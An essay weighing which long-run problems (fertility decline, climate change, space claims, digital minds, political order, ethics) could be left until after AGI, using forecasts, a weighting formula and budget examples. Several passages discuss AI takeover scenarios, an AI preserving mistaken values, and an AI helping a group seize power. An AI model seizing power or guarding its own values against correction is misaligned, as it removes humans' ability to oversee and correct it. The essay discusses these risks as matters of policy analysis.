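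A fertility programme could achieve even less. Raising the world's long-run fertility rate from about 1.5 to 1.66 would add 13 years' worth of innovation, from 73 to 86. That would make the difference only if AGI needed between 73 and 86 years' worth. Restoring replacement fertility would remove the deadline altogether, but nobody knows how to do it. Aris reports that Singapore committed about $5.5 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87. Geruso and Spears ask for basic research on why fertility is falling rather than a large programme to raise it. Research is cheap, so a 10% chance that it matters could be enough to justify some of it.

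### Warming on two timescales

Climate change differs from population decline because its harm has already begun. Heat, drought and floods will be damaging crops and displacing people during the AGI transition whether it comes in 2035 or 2080. Timing therefore strengthens the case for focusing on climate change, although it greatly weakens the case for focusing on population decline.

Warming this century probably won't cause an existential catastrophe directly; Ord puts the chance at one in a thousand. But it might make other dangers worse. Conflict over food and migration might make governments trust each other less and cut corners in a race to build AGI. If that raised the risk from AGI from 10% to 10.2%, the increase would be twice Ord's whole estimate for climate change. Governments might also quarrel over attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which one country could try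 without the others' agreement. Each of these steps is plausible, but the size of their combined effect is a guess.

The climate responds slowly, so cutting carbon dioxide emissions today makes little difference to temperatures over the next 15 or 20 years. If AGI arrives in 2040, cuts made now would barely affect temperatures during the transition. Flood defences, food reserves and heat-tolerant crops would help more, because they work as soon as people have them. Cutting emissions now would be much more valuable if AGI arrives in 2080.

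A declining population wouldn't help limit warming in either case. Countries need to stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere within the next few decades. Geruso and Spears explain that a change in fertility barely alters the size of the population over that time, because the children already alive will grow up and have children of their own.

After emissions stop, temperatures stay high for centuries unless somebody removes carbon dioxide from the air, and ice sheets keep melting for thousands of years. Climate change therefore lasts longer than most problems, but that gives longtermists a reason to focus on it only if later people can't reverse it.

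A far more capable civilisation could probably reverse most climate change. Removing a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne would cost $100 trillion. That is roughly what the world economy produces in a year now, but it would be about 2% of a year's output for an economy 50 times as large. Like the cost of deflecting an asteroid, this cost doesn't depend on how many people share it, so depopulation without AGI would make the burden on each person far heavier. Split among ten billion people, it would be $10,000 each, compared with $1 million each among 100 million. Population decline and climate change are therefore both most dangerous if progress stalls before AGI.

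Some losses would remain even with AGI, such as coastal sites that the sea had already destroyed. Like the extinction of the uncollected beetle in the protected forest, they would be permanent but hard to count as persistent path-dependence. Burning coal also permanently deprives survivors of a later collapse of fuel they could use to industrialise again. That matters only if civilisation collapses before AGI makes coal irrelevant.

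### What lets a slow problem keep its claim

A problem's early onset strengthens the case for working on it only if the remedy also works early. A child born in 2027 will start work around 2050, and until then will be supported by a shrinking workforce. If AGI arrives before 2050, higher birth rates can't supply any researchers for the transition, but ageing will already be affecting it. Aris reports that over a fifth of Singapore's people are now older than 65. A longtermist worried about the effects of ageing on the transition should therefore look for ways to help old societies govern themselves well.

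A slow problem counts as long-term only if people could not reverse it with the technology they will have after AGI, and most slow problems fail this test. The lives that people would have lived during a population decline are an exception, because no later recovery brings them back. *After the Spike* gives this loss much more weight than the chapter does. It asks readers to imagine that half the people they love had never existed, and argues that more good lives make the world better. Someone who thinks the average life does more harm than good, for instance because of the animals people eat, would reject this. Even if this argument is right, the loss is small relative to the number of possible future lives. Thirty billion missing lives would be an enormous loss by any ordinary standard, but they are only 0.03% of the 100 trillion lives in Greaves and MacAskill's more modest future.

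A slow problem can also count as long-term if it changes who holds power when AGI arrives, or what they value. Differences in fertility could eventually shift the balance of power between countries. China's fertility rate is about 1.25 children per woman and America's was 1.66, so over one generation births in China would fall by about a quarter relative to births in the United States. But the children born in that generation would still be young in 2035, so this matters only if the transition comes later.

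Hanson describes a more dramatic change in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*. He expects the economy to decline for several centuries, until insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, grow to replace everyone else. A group of one million that doubled every 25 years would pass a billion in 250 years. These groups would probably discard many of the values people hold now, as happened when Christians replaced pagans in the declining Roman Empire.

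Geruso and Spears doubt that any group can sustain high fertility. "High fertility" used to mean six children and now often means two and a half, and many children leave the group they grew up in. They cite simulations in which a very fertile minority would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. If they are right, such groups can't be counted on to end the decline, but there is also less reason to fear that they will become most of the world's population. Either way, these groups could dominate by numbers alone only if AGI did not arrive for centuries.

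Attitudes could change much faster than population size. Geruso and Spears conjecture that people who won't make sacrifices so that billions can live in the next century are unlikely to make them for trillions in the distant future. They call this idea "squishy" and don't prove it. But if AGI locks in the values of the people who control it, a general belief that it doesn't matter whether future people exist could do far more lasting damage than three centuries of low fertility. On this view, the promising work is to change how people think about future lives, which could succeed even if birth rates never rose.

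Population politics could do lasting harm even sooner. A public health colleague warned Geruso and Spears that opponents of equality would use the fear of depopulation to justify repression. Governments have tried to force people to have children before, and Geruso and Spears write that these policies did terrible harm without changing overall fertility. A government could restrict women's education or access to contraception within a year, but the decline it feared would take centuries. If AGI then made that government's power permanent, the restrictions could outlast any shortage of people.

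## Which problems can be left to those who live after AGI?

Carbon dioxide emitted before AGI could still be removed from the air afterwards, and a society with AGI could probably afford to do it. Climate change is therefore a good candidate for deferral, which means leaving a problem to people or AI systems after the AGI transition on the grounds that they will be better able to solve it.

People who live after AGI should know more than we do and have far more resources. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI systems do as much research as people do, their research effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, if the work could be divided perfectly, a project that would occupy all of those systems for a year would take about two weeks if it started a year later, and 14 hours if it started a year after that. Much of the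 work people do before then might be wasted. A chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today mainly helps patients who fall ill before AI can do the searching.

Later people will also be able to observe the problem directly, whereas anyone who drafts laws for digital minds today has to guess what those minds will be like. Hanson applied this reasoning to the danger from AI itself in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought it was too early to put much effort into reducing that danger, because people would understand it better later and the resources had other uses in the meantime.

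An aligned AI does what somebody wants, so which problems it solves depends on who controls it and what they ask for. This weakens the case for deferring every problem except alignment, as some people who expect superintelligent AI would do. They argue that a misaligned AI will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one will solve our other problems for us.

### A test for waiting

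MacAskill and Moorhouse think deferral is right in many cases. They recommend preparing now when a challenge will arrive before AI can help with it, or when a chance to deal with it will disappear early. Early work can also be worthwhile if it changes how soon AI helps, who gets its help or what its advice is like. These criteria suggest four questions to ask about any problem:

1. Will the decision still be open?
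2. Will the people or AI systems in charge want to solve the problem?
3. Will they be able to?
4. Does early work gain anything that later work cannot?

A problem can wait if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. Drug discovery and nanotechnology come close to passing this test. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology late in the transition, although they would still like a few people to become experts in it. The test is demanding. Even if each of the first three answers has an independent 80% chance of being yes, there is only a 51% chance that all three are.

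Solving a problem takes more than knowing the answer. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials who have never used an AI adviser may not trust one in a crisis. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill expected governments to take up AI advice more slowly than companies, partly because of rules on privacy and procurement. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether Congress could sit around the clock to keep up, but MacAskill doubted that this would come close to being enough. Changing the procurement rules now makes sense even for someone who wants to defer everything else. A few months could matter a great deal, because if AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, getting that effort three months earlier more than doubles the amount available at any given date.

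### Space

Later generations can decide how to divide the galaxy only if nobody divides it up before them, since the first owners might keep their star systems indefinitely. Settlement can wait, but only if people set rules early to delay it.

The first decision that could settle the question is probably a rule about mining asteroids or the Moon. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. If the rule lets a company keep whatever it mines from an asteroid, other companies could cite it to claim a planet. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) calls the likely outcome "seizers keepers" and notes that the United States already takes a very permissive view of private extraction.

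As a precaution, the next space treaty or law could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims to own something there. MacAskill thinks such a requirement could pass without much resistance, since the governments involved don't expect rapid expansion into space. Restrictions could also begin automatically, for instance when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Both measures would leave the question of who should own the stars to people who know more, though a country with a large enough lead might ignore these restrictions.

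Nobody knows how large a lead the first country to expand into space would have. Forethought's list of its papers, *Our research*, summarises an estimate by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, who see about an 85% chance that growth in space would give the first mover a big lead that others could still close, and about a 5% chance that it would make a decisive strategic advantage possible. These figures are judgements, but they suggest that other countries would probably have time to respond.

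That time would run out once probes left for distant stars, because nobody could call them back or punish the societies they founded. In another paper on Forethought's list, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor develop a proposal for every probe to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". It would enforce a narrow universal code in the new colony and copy itself into any probes the colony sent out. They acknowledge that this risks lock-in. Somebody would have to write the code before the first probe left, and any mistake in it would spread with the settlers.

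### Digital minds

Digital minds could far outnumber biological people, so the rules for treating them might affect almost everyone who ever lives. Later scientists may understand consciousness far better than we do, which is a good reason to wait before settling those rules. But the people in charge may not want to act on what the scientists learn, because anyone who owns AI workers will lose money if those workers gain a right to wages.

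Developers can also influence what AI systems say about themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many customers to want companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. Developers also have an incentive to train AI systems to welcome servitude or deny that they are sentient. Both kinds of training make what the systems say about their feelings unreliable as evidence. If today's models learn to deny having feelings, and later models learn from their text, investigators after AGI could learn little by asking the later models.

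A company's policy on how its models describe themselves may be the earliest decision that could settle the question of AI rights, long before any parliament debates it. James Tillman, in a paper on Forethought's list, gives four reasons why today's choices about AI behaviour might persist in far more capable systems: training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations. A law that treated AI systems purely as property could also persist, because people would build businesses that depend on it.

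Granting AI systems full rights now would not safely keep the question of AI rights open. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, a system that started as one copy and doubled every month would have more than eight billion votes after 33 months. Rights could also make an AI takeover easier by giving AI systems legitimate power, although they might instead give those systems less reason to attempt one.

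More modest standards would be easier to revise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring that sentient digital minds can express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say when they want to leave their circumstances. If one asked to stop permanently, the law might forbid reloading it from a saved copy. In his later essay for Forethought, MacAskill also encourages companies to hire people to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has done. He thinks the discussion so far has concentrated on consciousness and suffering, and should also cover economic and political rights.

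### The political order

The political order is the worst problem to leave until after AGI, because it determines who will make all the other decisions. A group could seize power with the help of AI well short of superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before that of AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who already have some power than win power on its own. If the group succeeded, it would also control the later superintelligence that everyone else had hoped would put things right.

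Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide whom it obeys, and that decision could settle who holds power afterwards, though it might not look political. Forethought considers the project's own governing board the most obvious choice. If superintelligent labour soon made up more than 99% of the economy, the company's articles of association could in effect become a constitution, and the board could determine what happened next to the whole world, including whether to hand power back to governments or the public.

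Governments can prepare by buying military AI from several suppliers, and developers can build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Companies can limit what even their senior executives can do with the most powerful models. Somebody also has to work out in advance what an AI should do when a president's orders seem to conflict with the constitution.

Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning, and both value having all the world's resources at 100, four fifths at 95, a fifth at 70 and none at 0. If the winner takes everything, each country's expected value is 50. If they agree beforehand that the winner will leave the loser a fifth, it rises to 82.5. After the race, the winner would have no selfish reason to make the same agreement, because sharing would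 reduce the value of its share from 100 to 95. The countries therefore have to agree early and find a way to bind the winner, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very challenging.

Better knowledge after AGI wouldn't solve these problems by itself. In elections to the British House of Commons, for example, each voter still chooses one candidate, and whoever gets the most votes in a district wins. Researchers have spent decades identifying better methods, but MacAskill observes that major institutions have hardly used them, because a new voting method changes who has power.

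*Liberalism Forever* (2026) leaves less of the political order for later people to choose. It argues that markets and democracy should govern the far future, including large-scale settlement of space, and examines whether the assumptions behind the usual arguments for both will still hold. Because it concerns the best institutions rather than the best outcomes, later people could still use voting and trade to reach results that nobody has imagined. But Forethought warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once human labour has no economic or military value. Democracy could therefore be lost during the transition even if it is the best system for the far future.

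### Unsettled questions in ethics

Ethics seems much easier to leave for later. Nobody can take control of the answer to whether creating a happy person makes the world better, and a mistaken theory published in 2026 won't stop philosophers from refuting it a century later. AI systems may also become far better than people at thinking about such questions.

The danger in leaving moral questions to later generations is that somebody acts on an answer too soon. The earliest decision that could settle such questions permanently may be a developer's choice to give a very powerful AI fixed moral views. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill prefers AI systems that are uncertain about ethics and want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. An AI with a slightly mistaken way of reasoning about morality might correct itself, whereas an AI with slightly mistaken values would probably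 try to preserve them. He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial. Systems of this kind could also be harder to control, since an AI that reasoned badly might act on its conclusions against its users' wishes.

Even a society that had kept every option open might struggle to use its AI systems' answers. Philosophers have no agreed way to check an answer about whether creating happy people is good, as mathematicians can check a proof. Everyone might accept an AI's answer only because it was persuasive. It would be useful to collect high-quality data now on what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad, so that developers can measure and improve AI systems' philosophical reasoning sooner. MacAskill also suggests that donors pay for large amounts of research by AI systems on such questions as soon as the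 research is good enough.

### Rules that expire

Sometimes people need a rule before they know what the right rule is. For these cases Forethought recommends explicitly temporary commitments that lapse after a period such as 20 years unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations to replace them started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

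AGI makes it harder to choose when a rule should expire. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, a 20-year rule would span two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a rule could instead expire after the world's computers have done a certain amount of computation.

What happens after a rule expires can matter more than when it expires. It is safer to make permissions temporary and keep protections in force until people agree on something better. When a mining licence lapses, the asteroid has no owner again and people can reconsider what to do with it, but if a ban on claiming asteroids lapses, the strongest country can take them all. An agreement to share power after AGI should not lapse soon after the race to AGI ends, because that is when the loser would need it most.

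### The long reflection

The most ambitious form of deferral is the long reflection, a period in which humanity settles what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. On Ord's account, humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is very low, then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its full potential. *Quotes about the long reflection* records MacAskill's early hope that people with very different values could all support the long reflection as a goal, which would help them coordinate. Ord imagined it might last centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

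There is a case for such a long wait. If people could flourish across the galaxy for a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would take up only one hundred-thousandth of that time. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, argues that launching a superintelligence with the values humanity held in 2025 might itself be an existential catastrophe, judged by later values. If so, a wise society would be willing to wait millennia.

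But humanity would also have to survive the wait. If the risk of catastrophe after the period of peril is 0.01% per century, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1% over a reflection of 10,000 years and about 63% over a million years. This risk counts against waiting only if people would be safer after spreading to other stars. Another commenter in the same discussion thinks they might be, because most of the dangers could be local.

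Hanson (2021) objects to the whole proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. In passages quoted in the forum discussion, he argues that small choices by many people often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are practically impossible to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. The reflection might then continue forever if a small group could veto any proposal to end it.

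One reader replied that the ban need only cover changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that if people are willing to give up enough to reverse a change, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. He is right that there is no sharp line, but launching a probe at close to the speed of light is clearly harder to undo than building a city. A ban on such launches would also need much less policing than a ban on social change. Bans would work best on things that few people urgently want. Another commenter pointed out that nobody would accept a ban lasting thousands of years on treatments that let people live past 120.

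Even a narrow ban would be hard to maintain or to end. Suppose 100 powers agree not to settle other stars until all of them consent. If each is 95% likely to consent, the chance that all do is only 0.6%. If any one of them could break the agreement, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any century, one of them will probably break it within a thousand years. An enforcer strong enough to stop them could also refuse to let the reflection end.

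According to *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity could not virtually eliminate existential risk without first making large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and human enhancement. People were supposed to reflect on these decisions before making them. This is a strong objection to treating security and reflection as separate stages. People would have to make some of these decisions early and try to keep them as reversible as safety allows.

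Competition between rivals might prevent a long pause from ever starting. MacAskill describes slowing the intelligence explosion as a prisoner's dilemma, because if the United States slows down, China could gain by speeding up. He sees some hope because political leaders would rather not gamble on an economy that doubles every six months. Each side would also soon discover cheating and could respond, which would give both a reason to keep cooperating. Avi Parrack, in a paper on Forethought's list, thinks the United States could probably slow down without falling behind, since it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. These arguments make a pause of months or years more believable, but they give little reason to expect one of 10,000 years.

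### Aiming for a good position

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, his name for a society that is well placed to reach an excellent future even if nobody can yet describe that future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares such a society to people lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

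MacAskill rejects designing a utopia, because later generations have usually found past utopias appalling. He also thinks Karl Popper's advice to solve the most urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because when many huge problems arrive together, people still have to decide which comes first, and whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to prepare. He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, such goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war.

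People can start working towards viatopia without a worldwide halt, which makes it more practical than the long reflection. But it is hard to tell whether a society is on track for the best future when nobody knows what that future is. Viatopia's features can also conflict. MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, and he wants the arrangements that keep them possible to be hard to overturn. If those arrangements turned out to be mistaken, they would also be hard to correct.

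*The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a less structured hope. People seem to have overcome some of their failings over a very long period, though nobody quite knows how. We could therefore preserve the conditions in which this happened and give nobody the power to permanently derail further progress. This requires less agreement about goals, but it is hard to preserve the right conditions without knowing which ones mattered. Some conditions, such as rulers' dependence on other people's labour, may not survive AGI.

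### If the transition goes badly

Deferring problems works only if someone suitable will be there to take them over. After an AI takeover, they would pass to the AI, and after a coup, to a dictator. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the transition ends in one of these ways and none of the deferred problems is solved, and that otherwise later people solve them all. Each problem then has an 80% chance of being solved. But the failures would all happen together, so deferring ten problems means a 20% chance that all ten go unsolved, and deferring more makes a good transition more important.

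Deferral therefore supports AGI safety work but cannot replace it, because an AI takeover has to be prevented before it happens. Hanson's advice in 2019 was different: work on the danger later, but still in time. That advice was more reasonable when AGI seemed further away, and it gets weaker as AI becomes more capable. Researchers may be able to hand much alignment work to AI systems before AGI arrives, but they first need good reason to trust those systems.

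Early work on the values of AI systems could do some good even if safety efforts failed and an AI took over. MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave them a flourishing society on Earth and keep only the resources outside the solar system for itself. A treaty about the stars probably would not help after a takeover, because an AI that had overpowered its makers would have little reason to honour it.

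## How much weight should a late AGI, or none, receive?

We can leave a problem to the people who live after AGI only if AGI arrives before the problem does its damage. Someone certain that AGI would come by 2040 could set aside any harm after that date that AGI would undo. Nobody has good grounds for that certainty, so problems that develop slowly should still receive some weight.

### What forecasters expect

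The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts two milestones. The first is an "automated coder", which an AI company would value so highly that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The second is AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. Its model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. One member, Brendan Halstead, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

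Kokotajlo's simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programming at AI companies. He estimates that AI now doubles engineers' speed, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that this gain doubles every five months. He also estimates that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19, which the trend would reach in about 21 months. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considers plausible, the same method gives about 44 months. The starting point matters less than whether the trend continues. Part of the evidence for the trend comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who the group suspects overestimate the benefit.

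All these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out any slowdown that governments might impose, so the actual date could be later even if the group is right about the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a different definition of AGI and no such condition. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If the panel does agree, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters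 also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying by the condition's 80% probability gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

Kokotajlo's 2028 forecast and the panel's 2050 forecast are for different achievements, so the 22-year gap overstates their disagreement. Their forecasts for software are much closer. The median expert on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how long AI will take to get from programming to every other desk job. The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Its experts expected AI to handle tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, but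 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

### Weighing a harm by its date

A simple formula turns these forecasts into a weight for a future harm. Let P be the chance that AGI arrives by the date t when the harm would occur, and let s be the share of the harm that would survive AGI. Then

weight = (1 − P) + P × s

The first term covers worlds where AGI comes later than t or never, and the second covers worlds where it comes in time but leaves some of the harm. For a harm after 2100, with s at 5%, a 90% chance of AGI by then gives 10% + 4.5%, or 14.5%. An 80% chance gives 20% + 4%, or 24%.

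The 5% is an assumption that nobody has measured. The table shows how much depends on it. Every row uses the panel's forecasts except the last, which uses the 90% forecast that Forethought cites.

| Date of harm | Chance of AGI by then | Weight if s = 5% | Weight if s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| 2050 | 40% | 62% | 80% |
| 2065 | 60% | 43% | 70% |
| 2100 | 80% | 24% | 60% |
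| 2100 | 90% | 14.5% | 55% |

For a harm in 2100, changing the probability of AGI by then from 80% to 90% changes the weight by less than ten percentage points. Raising s from 5% to 50% changes it by at least 36 points. For the slowest problems, what AGI would repair therefore matters more than when it will come, though longtermists argue far more about the timing.

The right value of s depends on the problem. It is close to zero for carbon dioxide that a rich society would remove from the air, and close to one for a species that nobody can bring back. For each problem, s is an average over the ways the transition could go. If AGI killed everyone, a shortage of births would do no further harm. If AI systems kept enforcing a cruel farming law after people had stopped wanting meat, s could exceed one, because AGI would have prolonged a harm that might otherwise have ended.

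Societies may also take time to put AGI to use. If they need 15 years to apply it to a problem, the weight on a harm in 2065 depends on the chance of AGI by 2050, not by 2065. With s at 5%, this delay raises the weight from 43% to 62%.

### A model in which the present order can end

The formula treats the harm as given. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) builds a similar discount into a full economic model to judge whether faster science is good for the world. It compares the present course with one in which all science stops for a year. A year of science eventually raises incomes by about 0.25% and lengthens lives slightly, but it also brings forward by a year the date when small groups can engineer pandemics much deadlier than natural ones. Clancy calls the period after that date the "time of perils", which in his model covers only biological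 danger.

The benefits arrive slowly. Clancy assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become an invention, and the invention takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered pandemic could cross borders within weeks, and he expects the danger to begin in about 15 years.

Over such long periods, extinction or an AGI that transforms the economy may make past trends useless as a guide. Clancy calls this leaving the current "epistemic regime". In his basic model, a pause in science changes neither the chance of leaving the regime nor the value of what follows, so everything after that point cancels out of the comparison. This amounts to setting s at zero for gains in health and income.

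To estimate how likely the regime is to end, Clancy starts with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts in particular risks debated long-run dangers in 2022. The superforecasters' median answers imply a 0.9% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than engineered pandemics. The superforecasters also gave a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by then, which Clancy takes as the best available sign of transformative AI. He treats the two outcomes as mutually exclusive and adds them to get 3.65%, or about 0.05% a year when spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023. The experts' figures of 5.1% and 25% add up to 30.1%, or about 0.46% a year.

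Clancy considers these rates too low, partly because the world could change in other ways. His preferred rate combines three estimates:

- 1.6% a year for AGI, which implies a 27.5% chance by 2043 and lies within the range of 10% to 45% given by a panel at the funder Open Philanthropy
- 0.08% for extinction from other causes, based on Ord's figures
- 0.3% for a major economic break, on the ground that productivity growth has had one large break, in the 1930s, since about 1700

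He rounds the total to 2% a year. The choice makes an enormous difference to how long the present regime is likely to last:

| Source of the rate | Chance per year of leaving | Chance of lasting to 2100 | Chance of lasting to 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.05% | 96% | 92% |
| Domain experts | 0.46% | 70% | 44% |
| Clancy's choice | 2% | 21% | 3% |

Clancy's 21% for 2100 happens to be close to the 20% chance of no AGI by then implied by the 2026 panel. The superforecasters in the tournament seem to have expected something very different, but their question was about the world economy growing by 15% a year, and AGI could exist without causing that. For slow problems the growth question may be the better one, because if AGI didn't make the world much richer, the world couldn't pay to remove a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

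If the present regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting until the biological danger begins, but only a 22% chance of lasting until the benefits of this year's science arrive. Expecting AGI early therefore weakens the case for faster science. Clancy chose this high rate partly to make the test harder, and the case still holds. In his preferred version of the model, if there is no new biological danger, a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The figure falls to 68 with the deaths implied by superforecasters' answers, and to 48 with those implied by the experts' answers.

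The result can reverse if a pandemic could also end civilisation, because humanity would then lose everything after the present regime too. In the preferred version, using the experts' forecasts, a year of science is worth about eight days of the whole world's present welfare but adds a 0.023% chance of extinction. The benefit and the risk balance if the future after the present regime is worth 95 years of present welfare, and the pause is better if that future is worth more. With the superforecasters' much lower estimate of extinction risk, the break-even point is nearly 19,000 years.

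A longtermist who expects civilisation to last a million years would prefer the pause on either estimate. Clancy resists this conclusion because the dangerous discoveries may already exist, in which case stopping science would prevent nothing. Faster science might also produce defences sooner and shorten the dangerous period. He puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%, but admits that those cases could dominate the expected value if the loss were large enough. He doesn't do that calculation because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. Anyone who finds expected value persuasive in the rest of the longtermist argument would need a reason not to calculate it here.

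His 6% also depends on giving the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right. One of his reasons is that people who worry more about AI also seem more pessimistic about unrelated risks. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a catastrophe from natural causes such as asteroids or supervolcanoes by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Another reason is the forecasting record of superforecasters and experts, though he considered that record scant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since checked 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did equally well overall. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters, though it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

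### Should people act as if AGI is near?

So far we have weighted near and late AGI by how likely each is. Many people would instead act mainly as if AGI is near, even if they think a later date is more likely. If AGI comes in five years, only people already at work can affect how it goes. If it comes in fifty, most of the work can be done by others, who will know more about the systems they have to make safe. One more person working today therefore has more influence if AGI is near.

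Slow projects are also worth less because AGI may arrive before they take effect. A commenter on Brundage (2022), *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, points out that a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median date for AGI is 20 years away. On the panel's figures, a project that matures in 2050 has about a 60% chance of being ready before AGI.

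Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, doubts that the date of AGI should affect most decisions. He thinks better risk assessment, AI regulation and competent people in government would help whether AGI came early or late, and that plans should differ only at extremes such as one year against a hundred. But his examples are all work on AI, and the date can determine whether someone should work on AI or on a slow problem. Several commenters also found that dates mattered a great deal to their own choices. One, a safety researcher, would scale up the best existing methods with five years left, look for new concepts with ten, and train people and clarify the problems with twenty. Another thought that an early AGI favours recruiting technical researchers, a somewhat later one favours policy, and a late one favours broad longtermism and widening the range of beings people care about.

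*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues the opposite, that a late AGI deserves more work. It puts the median date for AGI at about 2075 because AGI probably still needs significant new ideas, and spending more on computers does little to speed up the few people who find them. On this view, language models have learned many partial concepts from data but can't rework them to fit new situations as people do. Recent progress in programming is some evidence against this, though a commercial product can improve quickly without gaining that ability.

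The post's argument about funding doesn't depend on its forecast. Suppose everyone correctly believes that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. If each funder then pays for only the top few projects on the same list, all the money goes to work that helps within ten years. A project that would help in thirty gets nothing, although a sensible division would give it some money. People then stop proposing such projects, and funders see no good ones to support.

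This is a strong argument for projects that nobody can speed up later. A programme whose participants are now children has to start decades before it can help, and so does an effort to change what a generation believes. The argument is much weaker for work that people could begin in 2045 and finish by 2050, because if AGI is late, they can do it then and may do it better.

The two sides also disagree about what anyone could achieve in a short time. The post's author believes that if AGI comes in five years, nobody will solve alignment in time and everyone will die. If so, the urgency of that case is little reason to focus on it. Someone who thinks a few more years of ordinary safety work would greatly reduce the danger should draw the opposite conclusion.

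### Dividing a budget

Suppose a donor has $100 million and thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI comes early and a 20% chance that it comes late or never. Others already spend $400 million on work for the early case and $20 million on the late case. Assume that in each case every doubling of total spending removes the same share of the danger, and that the two dangers threaten equally valuable futures.

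The good that an extra dollar does is then proportional to the probability of the case divided by the money already committed to it. This ratio starts at 0.8/400 for the early case and 0.2/20 for the late one, so a dollar does five times as much good in the late case. The first $80 million should go to the late case, which raises its total to $100 million and makes the two ratios equal. The donor should divide the remaining $20 million four to one in favour of the early case, so the late case gets $84 million of the donor's money despite being less likely.

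Small changes in the assumptions produce very different answers:

| What the donor believes | For an early AGI | For a late AGI or none |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | $16m | $84m |
| Others spend only $100m on the early case | $76m | $24m |
| Work for the late case is half as effective | $62m | $38m |
| The late problem threatens a tenth as much value | $100m | $0 |

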